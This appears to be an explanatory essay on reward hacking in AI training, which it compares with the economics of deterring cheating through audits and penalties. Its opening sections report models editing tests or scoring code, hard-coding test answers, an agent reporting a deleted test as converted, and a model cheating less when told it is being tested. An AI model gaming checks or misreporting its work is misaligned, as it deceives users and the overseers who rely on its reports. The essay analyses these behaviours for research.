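# Raising the Cost of Gaming an Imperfect Objective

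## Specification gaming and what it means to make it costly

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a measure of success but fails at what the measure stands for. Machine learning researchers also call it reward hacking. A standard example involves the computer game Coast Runners. The designers of an AI system wanted its boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, and they gave it points for hitting green blocks along the track to help it learn. Those points changed the best strategy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly (Google DeepMind, 2020). The example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

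People game specifications too. Some universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Goodhart's law describes the general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The obvious response is to repair the measure, as the boat's designers could have done by dropping the points for green blocks. But a repaired measure usually has errors of its own. Another response is to accept that the measure has errors and try to make exploiting them more costly than doing the task. Tax authorities do roughly this: they cannot check every return, but they can make cheating likely to lose people money on average.

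### A coding model and its tests

Suppose a company wants a model to repair bugs in its software. The repaired code should work on every input customers will send, and the next programmer should be able to understand it. This is the true objective, meaning what the designer wants, and usually nobody can measure it in full. So the company writes a set of tests, runs them on the model's code and awards one point if they all pass. The point is the proxy, the score that training optimises in place of the true objective. The model can earn it by repairing the bug, or by changing the expected answer in the test file to match what the broken code produces. Broken code with a rewritten test is a hack, a single output that scores well on the proxy but fails the true objective.

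METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described leading models trying, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had already tried the tasks on humans and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating. The coding problems in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) deliberately let an agent cheat by editing the test files or by "hard-coding" the tests, which means writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

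Specification gaming also happens outside the laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent assigned to update a set of tests. The agent failed to convert one test and deleted it. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, but in its report to the user it put a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

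Cheating rates vary widely between models. The AI safety company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which they cheat. As of early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figures may somewhat understate the models' tendency to cheat. In a quick, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added one line telling it that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour.

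*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*(x,y)$ for the true value of an output $y$ on a task $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy. The two values can differ a good deal without harm, as long as they rank outputs in the same order. For example, the company's proxy does harm when it gives a score of 0 to an honest repair that fixes most of the bug but leaves one test failing, and a score of 1 to the rewritten test.

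### How training turns a score into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithm relies only on the score, so if the model earns a high score in a way the designer dislikes, and the score doesn't reflect that, the algorithm still makes that output more likely.

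For language models, the score usually comes from either a reward model or an automatic verifier. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. In the usual set-up, people pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores. An automatic verifier is a program that checks the output directly, such as a set of software tests or a checker for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

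Reward models and verifiers fail in different ways. As Wang and colleagues explain, a reward model tends to pick up features that happened to correlate with human approval, such as an authoritative tone, and the policy can then produce the tone without the substance. A verifier is harder to fool with style, but it checks only the answer, so it gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound derivation. If the policy can access the verifier's files, it can also change them.

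Much current training turns these scores into adjustments by comparing attempts with one another. The method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task the policy makes a group of attempts, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Each attempt then gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)},$$

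that is, the distance between its reward and the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the differences are zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

To see how this affects a hack, suppose that in each group of eight attempts at a coding task, one rewrites the tests without the verifier detecting it. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

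| Honest passes | Hacks | Failures | Advantage of each pass, hack included | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Within any one group, a hack gets exactly as much reinforcement as an honest solution, but the amount varies widely between groups. If the model can nearly always do the task, the hack gets little reinforcement because most other attempts also succeed. If the model cannot do the task at all, the hack gets seven times as much because nothing else worked. This kind of training therefore teaches gaming fastest on tasks that are too hard, or that are impossible because somebody left out a file.

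### Why a proxy without errors is out of reach

Could a designer avoid all this by choosing the proxy more carefully? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for the conditions under which a proxy is safe to optimise whatever route the optimisation takes. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. They call the proxy and the true objective hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

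$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. This seems to suggest that a proxy can safely leave something out.

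This encouraging result fails if a robot sometimes acts at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, nine days in ten, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy scores the attic robot 0.9 and the kitchen robot 0, while the owner values them at 0.9 and 1. The proxy now ranks the attic robot higher although the owner prefers the kitchen robot, so the previously harmless omission has become an error that optimisation could exploit.

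Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two degenerate cases: one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value, or both rank all policies identically. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can make one random choice at the start and stick with the result. Such a mixture can play a policy that is best by both measures with probability $\lambda$, and one that is worst by both otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture passes through every value between worst and best on both measures. Any other policy therefore matches the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ on the proxy and the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$ on the true objective, for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them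 scores higher than that policy on one measure and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair therefore needs $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, which means the two measures rank all policies identically.

The result still holds if one considers only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. But training changes a language model's probabilities by small amounts, so a finite list poorly describes the policies it can produce.

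A developer should conclude less from this than the bare theorem suggests, because the definition counts any reversal, however tiny and however unlikely training is to encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the resulting standard "clearly too restrictive". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but also calls it particularly strict, and proves a result about a set of two policies. Skalse and colleagues concede most of this themselves. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective, which developers don't need to worry about. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking. In earlier experiments that they cite, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward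 hacking in five.

The theorem does mean that a designer who leaves anything of substance out of the proxy cannot rule out hacks by inspecting the proxy alone. Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who continues to optimise rewards has to limit the set of possible policies or control how the optimisation proceeds.

### The price of a hack

Raising the cost of gaming is one way to do that. Write $G$ for the reward that a successful hack brings, $C$ for all the costs that come with it, and $H$ for the average payoff of honest work on the same task, after its own costs. Gaming is unattractive when

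$$G - C < H.$$

The designer aims to make cheating considerably harder than doing the job properly. This is a much weaker requirement than making cheating impossible, so the proxy may still have errors and hacks may still exist.

For a trained model, "cost" is shorthand for what training reinforces. Suppose that in a large group of attempts a share $q$ are hacks, worth $G - C$ each, and the rest are honest, worth $H$ on average. The group's mean reward is $q(G - C) + (1 - q)H$. A hack falls below that mean exactly when $G - C$ is smaller than $H$, in which case its advantage is negative and GRPO makes it rarer. The model doesn't need to represent $C$ or compare payoffs for this to happen.

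Designers can make gaming costly in three ways. They can discourage unusual behaviour by subtracting reward as the policy drifts away from a reference policy, the trusted model from which training started. They can penalise the hacks they detect, in which case the expected penalty is, in the simplest case, the chance of detection multiplied by the reward lost. Or they can make hacks difficult for the policy to find, for example by hiding some of the tests.

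Difficulty works differently from the other two because it does not change the reward. A hack that the policy never tries has no advantage, positive or negative, so training cannot reinforce it. If a hack turns up once in a million attempts, a training run of a hundred thousand attempts will probably miss it. But a single discovery can end this protection, because the successful attempt earns a large positive advantage and makes the hack more likely to recur. Difficulty lasts only if the checks also change, as they do with verifiers that keep adapting to the policy.

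Changing the right-hand side of the inequality can also make the hack unattractive. When a task is impossible, $H$ is zero, so only a cost as large as the whole reward will deter the hack. If the model can earn some reward by reporting that the task can't be done, $H$ is above zero and a smaller cost is enough.

None of this rules out calculation by the model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that explicitly reason about fooling the grader. It also quotes the researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A penalty could also influence a model that reasons about the grader through what it expects the checks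 to catch. That influence is only as reliable as the model's beliefs about the checks, and a model that concludes the exploit is legitimate may not expect a penalty at all.

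## How detection, penalty and honest effort set the price of gaming

The inequality $G - C < H$ is much older than language models. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

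Let $Y$ be the gain from an offence, $f$ the punishment expressed in money and $p$ the probability of conviction. The offender's expected utility is

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to $Y - pf$. If the honest alternative is worth nothing, the offence stops paying once

$$pf > Y,$$

that is, once the probability of conviction times the punishment exceeds the gain. A theft worth 100 that leads to conviction one time in ten needs a fine of more than 1,000. If honest work would have brought in 40, a fine of more than 600 is enough.

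A 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected loss, but they deter equally only if the offender is indifferent to risk. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment than to a higher chance of conviction, and that the reverse is true of people who like risk. In the American data on seven felonies that Becker cites, the chance of conviction usually had the greater effect, which Becker took to mean that offenders, on balance, like risk.

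A government could reduce crime "almost at will", in Becker's words, by pushing $p$ close to 1 and setting $f$ above the gain from an offence. But police and courts cost money, and so do most punishments. A fine only moves money from one person to another, while a prison term harms the prisoner and costs the taxpayer money. Becker therefore looks for the policy that minimises the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. That policy usually leaves some offences undeterred. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very severely, because lowering $p$ saves money on detection and raising $f$ to match keeps the product $pf$ the same.

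### The rent on a fakeable feature

The designer of a score creates the gains from gaming it. Strategic classification studies this situation, in which a firm chooses a rule for sorting people and the people change what the rule measures. In most of its models, the firm can respond to an easily faked feature only by giving it less weight or dropping it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, also let the firm audit the feature.

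In their example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and assets. Applicants can raise their income honestly or inflate it on paper. They can earn the credential but cannot forge it, and they can misreport their assets but have no honest way to raise them. The lender multiplies each feature $j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Suppose every weight is 1 and an applicant falls short of the threshold by $g_0 = 1$.

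Faking has a cost even if nobody checks, such as the trouble of producing a false payslip. If a unit of faking on feature $j$ costs $c_j$, closing the whole gap costs $g_0 c_j / w_j$. The lender detects a fake on that feature with probability $p_j$. A detected applicant loses the loan and may also pay a penalty, so the amount at stake, $\Delta$, is the difference between the value of being accepted and the value of being caught. In the example these values are 1 and −1, so $\Delta = 2$. The full price of faking is then

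$$\frac{g_0 c_j}{w_j} + p_j \Delta.$$

| Way to close the gap | Price without audits | Price at 5% detection | Price at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreport assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At 5% detection, the applicant misreports assets because doing so costs 0.3, less than any other option. At 40%, misreporting costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead, which costs 0.6. In the notation of the earlier inequality, $G$ is the loan's value of 1 and $H$ is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Gaming yields $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ at 5% detection and $1 - 1.0 = 0$ at 40%.

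Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the saving from faking the rent. Let $\Phi$ be the price of the cheapest honest route. As long as that route is worth taking, the rent on feature $j$ is

$$D_j = \Phi - \frac{g_0 c_j}{w_j},$$

and faking that feature stops paying when

$$p_j \Delta \ge D_j.$$

The rent on assets is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so a detection rate of 20% is enough. The rent on income is 0.3, so a rate of 15% is enough. The lender needs both audits because, if it checks only assets, the applicant inflates income instead, at a price of 0.3.

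The condition changes when an applicant has no affordable honest route. Suppose the loan is worth 1 to the applicant, the credential costs 1.2, and raising income honestly costs even more. The applicant then chooses between faking and giving up. The rent is now the whole surplus from faking, $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so deterrence takes 40% detection instead of 20%. Deterrence also achieves less, because the applicant withdraws instead of improving. A coding model is in the same position when its task is impossible and it gets no reward for reporting that.

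The lender's scoring rule affects the rents. If the lender doubles the weight on assets and the applicant's shortfall stays at 1, the applicant can close the gap with a fake half as large. The cost of faking falls to 0.1, the rent rises to 0.5 and the necessary detection rate rises to 25%. A firm that relies more heavily on a fakeable signal therefore has to check it more often. But it can keep using the signal, which matters to honest applicants whose assets do show that they would repay.

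In this model, a fake's size does not affect its chance of detection. Raising the audit rate therefore never makes a fake smaller, but at some rate the applicant stops using it. If a check is better at catching large fakes, applicants may use several small ones instead. Suppose two features are equally hard to fake, and the chance of detecting a fake is 0.4 times the square of the share of the gap it closes. Closing the whole gap with one feature carries a 40% risk of detection, while closing half with each carries a 10% risk twice, or 19% in total.

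### Why the best audit leaves some gaming

Detection costs money in this model, as it does in Becker's. People differ in how much they lose when caught. Someone with $\Delta_t$ at stake stops faking only when $p \ge D/\Delta_t$, so deterring people with less to lose requires a higher $p$.

Suppose ten loan applicants would all misreport their assets, each with a rent of 0.4. Nine have a stake of 2. The tenth would lose the loan if caught but face no penalty, and so has a stake of 1. The lender must use one audit rate for everyone. Each deterred fake is worth 1 to the lender, and every ten percentage points of auditing cost 1. A rate of 20% deters the nine, for a net gain of $9 - 2 = 7$. Deterring the tenth as well takes a rate of 40%, which lowers the net gain to $10 - 4 = 6$, so the lender does better to let that applicant cheat.

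The general version replaces the ten applicants with a distribution of stakes. If $S(x)$ is the share of would-be gamers whose stake is at least $x$, $v$ is the value of deterring them all and $c_a$ is the cost of auditing everyone, the lender maximises

$$v\,S(D/p) - c_a\,p.$$

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, under a condition on the distribution's shape, any optimal policy between the extremes deters everyone whose stake exceeds some cut-off and tolerates the rest. The lender can find that cut-off from an estimate of the distribution. If the estimated share is never wrong by more than five percentage points, the resulting policy loses at most 10% of $v$ compared with the best one.

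Some gaming can therefore remain under a well-designed audit or a bad one, so a lender cannot judge its audit by counting the remaining cheats. The lender needs to know how much the next increase in auditing would cost and how many people it would deter. The best audit rate also depends on what the lender values. The calculation above assigns no value to catching a cheat who was not deterred, and including that value can move the best rate up or down.

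### Audits that accuse honest people

So far, every accusation has been correct. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti next suppose that an audit which catches a gamer with probability $p$ also flags an honest applicant with probability $\alpha p$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For example, half the applicants might be qualified and clear the threshold honestly, while the other half are unqualified and can clear it only by faking. Let the loan be worth 1, faking cost 0.4, the stake be 6 and $\alpha$ be 0.25.

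Unqualified applicants stop faking when the audit rate $p$ reaches 10%, because $0.4 + 6p$ then equals 1. Qualified applicants stop applying when $p$ rises above about 67%, because their expected loss from false accusations, $0.25 \times 6p$, then exceeds the value of the loan.

| Audit rate | Unqualified applicants | Qualified applicants | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fake | Apply | 50.0% |
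| 9% | Fake | Apply | 53.4% |
| 10% | Stop faking | Apply | 98.8% |
| 40% | Stop faking | Apply | 95.0% |
| 60% | Stop faking | Apply | 92.5% |
| 70% | Stop faking | Stop applying | 50.0% |

Accuracy jumps at the audit rate that just deters gaming, which is 10%, and falls above it because there are no more cheats to deter and extra audits can only fall on honest people. With a mixed population, accuracy rises gradually instead of jumping, but it still peaks. In a simulation of 12,000 varied applicants, the lender's own payoff was highest at an audit intensity of about 0.80, while social welfare, which also counts the harm to people falsely accused, was highest at about 0.75.

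False accusations can also weaken deterrence. If a person who improves honestly still faces an expected loss of $\alpha p \Delta$, the expected loss from gaming is only $(1-\alpha)p\Delta$ higher. An auditor that flagged honest and dishonest people equally often would therefore deter nobody, however severe the penalty. In the first lending example, with a rent of 0.4 and a stake of 2, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 would raise the necessary detection rate from 20% to about 27%.

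These errors also affect the case for Becker's cheap policy of rare, severe punishment. A 30% audit rate with a stake of 2 and a 10% rate with a stake of 6 have the same product, 0.6, and so deter the same gamers. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the 30% rate falsely accuses 7.5 of every 100 honest applicants and the 10% rate accuses 2.5. But each false accusation does more harm at the higher stake, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this harm grows faster than the stake $\Delta$, for example as $\Delta^2/2$. Each false accusation then does 2 units of harm at the lower stake and 18 at the higher, so the total harm per 100 honest applicants is 15 units with the 30% rate and 45 with the 10% rate.

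A lender that does not bear this harm will choose the largest penalty the law allows and audit as little as possible, while a planner who counts the harm will choose a moderate penalty and audit more. With the squared form of harm, the planner's best stake does not depend on the rent. So when gaming becomes more profitable, the planner should raise detection and keep the penalty the same.

This disagreement depends on the assumption that harm rises faster than the stake. If harm rose only in proportion, both regimes would do the same total harm, and the planner too would prefer the one with fewer audits. The assumption is plausible for people, since losing six months' income can be far more than six times as bad as losing one month's. In model training, severe, rare penalties face a different obstacle. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so one penalised hack among eight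 otherwise equal attempts gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100.

### A fixed number of audits

Many inspectors have a fixed staff, so they cannot buy more audits at a constant price and must decide whom to check. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) studied this problem in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, for agencies that hand out housing or loans based partly on what applicants report about themselves.

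In their model the resource is worth 1, lying costs nothing, and a liar who is caught loses the resource and pays a fine $c$. A lie that gets someone over the threshold, and that the agency audits with probability $a$, therefore gains

$$(1 - a) - ac = 1 - (1+c)a.$$

Honesty is at least as good as gaming when $a \ge 1/(1+c)$. This is the condition $p\Delta \ge D$ with $p = a$, a stake of $\Delta = 1+c$ and a rent of $D = 1$.

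The agency has $B$ audits to distribute. Estornell and colleagues show that when it gives the resource to everyone above a threshold, the best policy is to audit suspicious reports at random, each with equal probability. A report is suspicious if someone with the same known characteristics could have gained by making it falsely. Equal probability is best because every lie that clears the threshold benefits the applicant equally. If the agency checked some lies less often, applicants would tell those, so it should move audits towards them until all are equally risky.

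Suppose 100 reports clear the threshold and the agency can check 20. At an audit rate of 20%, it needs a fine of 4 to make lying pointless. If existing records already prove 40 of the reports true, the agency can spread the same 20 audits over the other 60. The audit rate rises to one in three, and a fine of 2 is enough. But working out which reports must be true can be computationally hard, and when it is, the whole policy is hard to compute too.

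If only $k$ applicants can have a home, the value of a lie depends on everyone else's score, and catching one liar moves somebody else up the list. Computing the best policy is then hard even with four applicants. Auditing $B$ of the top $k$ applicants at random still removes any gain from lying if the fine $c$ satisfies $(1+c)B/k \ge 1$. With 50 homes and 10 audits, the fine must again be at least 4.

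A cap on audits also makes it hard to choose what to audit when people have several ways to cheat. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider loan applicants who can each fake either of two features, with the pair varying by applicant. Auditing only one of a person's two features achieves nothing, because that person fakes the other. The lender therefore has to choose a limited set of features that contains as many complete pairs as possible. This is equivalent to picking a fixed number of people from a social network so that the group contains the most friendships. That problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. If the lender can instead buy unlimited audits at a fixed price each, an efficient method exists.

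Estornell and colleagues ask whether one person gains by lying while everyone else tells the truth, which doesn't rule out gains when many people lie at once. In their agency example, with 100 suspicious reports, 20 audits and a fine of 4, a lone liar gains nothing. But if 100 more people lie their way over the threshold, there are 200 suspicious reports, the audit rate drops to 10% and each lie gains $1 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. Honesty and mass lying are therefore both stable, depending on which one everyone expects.

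*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the pessimistic assumption that when several outcomes are stable, people settle on the one that is worst for the inspector. Most of the analysis concerns an inspector who pays for each audit and announces an audit rate for each kind of report, and the assumption has a sharp effect even in that setting.

In one example, half the applicants are of a low type and half are of a high type. The inspector pays 1 to anyone who reports the low type and 2 to anyone who reports the high type. A low-type applicant who claims to be high is audited with probability $p$ and, if audited, faces a penalty of 4. The applicant therefore expects $2 - 4p$ from lying and 1 from telling the truth, which are equal at $p = 1/4$. At that audit rate, every low-type applicant is willing to lie, and if they all do, the inspector's payoff is $1/4$.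 At a slightly higher rate, they all tell the truth and the payoff is close to $15/8$.

So an inspector who calculates the deterrence threshold and audits at exactly that rate may gain almost nothing. This example has no best rate. Any rate above one quarter works, and one closer to one quarter always works slightly better, but one quarter itself can fail. The inspector should therefore add a small margin, which loses very little here. Errors in estimating the rent are a reason to make the margin larger.

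In simulations with three types of applicant, Das and colleagues found populations in which the inspector did best to let people misreport. When most applicants really were of the highest type, paying everyone the top rate cost less than auditing enough to expose the few who were not. They also prove that a higher penalty never hurts the inspector, who can cut the audit rate in proportion and keep everyone's behaviour the same. Their audits never accuse an honest person, though, and false accusations are what made severe penalties harmful in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model.

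### Certain audits of village roads

These models assume that people know the audit rate and respond to it. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a grant from a national programme, typically about $8,800. Village officials could steal by listing more sand, rock or labour than they had paid for.

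Normally, a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose 283 villages, in groups of neighbours, and told them after the funding decision but before construction that they would certainly be audited. To make the promise credible, the audit agency sent letters and inspected one village in each area while work was under way. Auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecution was possible but rare, so the main threats were public shame, having to return the money and losing future projects.

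To measure theft independently, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much material it contained. Other surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Missing spending was the difference between what the village claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost. Some sand always blows away or sinks in, so Olken also built four short test roads without corruption to measure how much is normally lost.

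Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports a drop from 27.7% to 19.2%. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so most of the drop came from officials responding to the prospect of an inspection rather than from inspectors recovering money. Olken calculated that the savings more than covered the cost of the audits.

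This is good evidence that a higher audit rate deters theft, but the effect was limited. The rate rose to 25 times its former level, yet theft fell by less than a third, and almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken's explanation is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as poor paperwork, and rarely found evidence that could prove theft. The $p$ in the deterrence condition is the chance of catching a fake, which can be much lower than the audit rate. If an inspector visits every project but can prove only one theft in ten, $p$ is 10% and more visits can't raise it.

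Officials in the audited villages also benefited by giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives. The auditors checked whether the money had been spent on materials and wages, and wages paid to relatives passed that check. The lender who audited only assets had the same problem, because income went unchecked.

In some villages, Olken also invited hundreds more residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, in some cases with anonymous comment forms. On average this had little effect on missing spending. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had their own reasons to watch, but materials made up about three quarters of the cost. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that participation had a large effect in villages that were not certain to be audited, and none in villages that were. If this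 is right, the combined effect of two checks on the same behaviour may be smaller than the sum of their separate effects, because people leave the monitoring to the official inspector.

### Who pays the auditor

The Javanese audits worked even though, as J-PAL notes, many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that looked directly at what auditors gain from telling the truth. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants.

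The deterrent was already strong on paper. Each of these plants had to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. The regulator could close a plant that broke the rules, cut off its water and electricity, or revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the researchers estimated an honest audit would cost for most plants. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

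Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones.

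They also had the independent agency take readings at a sample of plants in the old system, to compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than an implausibly clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

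The new system raised the chance that a violation would reach the regulator, because auditors no longer lost business by reporting one and now faced checks of their own. The audit requirement and the legal penalties for plants were the same in both groups. A different set of auditors does not explain the improvement, since some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them.

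The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the plants with the highest readings. This fits the deterrence condition, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot separate the effect of who pays from the effects of the 20% checks or the higher fee. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy in the second year helped further. Both their experiment and Olken's support the claim that people respond to the chance of detection. Neither varied the size of the penalty, so they do not test whether only the product of that chance and the penalty matters.

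## Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Audits deter gaming only if someone can detect it. A designer can also penalize a model for behaving unlike a trusted reference policy, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A reward model typically learns from the reference policy's outputs, so its scores are least reliable on outputs that policy almost never produces. Penalizing those outputs should keep the model close to outputs that the reward model scores fairly accurately.

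The usual charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a task $x$ it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the policy $\pi$ matches the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on outputs that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training from human feedback usually maximises the average proxy reward minus a multiple of this divergence,

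$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\tilde r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

### What a rare output costs

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never above zero, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning,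 and notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a hack has reference probability $\varepsilon$ and earns $\Delta$ more than every other output. Under the best policy, the odds of the hack are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\Delta/\beta} \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta - \beta\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\beta}\right).$$

The hack becomes more likely than everything else combined once $\Delta$ exceeds $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is also the penalty on a policy that always produces the hack. The numbers below are for a hack with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward gain of 1.

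| $\beta$ | Price of the hack | Odds of the hack | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.07 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 485 | 99.8% |

Halving $\beta$ takes the model from rarely using the hack to using it almost always. Because $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown, a designer can easily choose a $\beta$ low enough for the hack to dominate.

The penalty depends on how rare an output is under the reference policy, and rarity is only a rough sign that something is wrong. If a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, the factor $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ is the same for both, so the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy repairs a certain bug once in 1,000 attempts and rewrites the tests once in 100. The optimal policy then rewrites the tests ten times for every honest repair, whatever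 the value of $\beta$.

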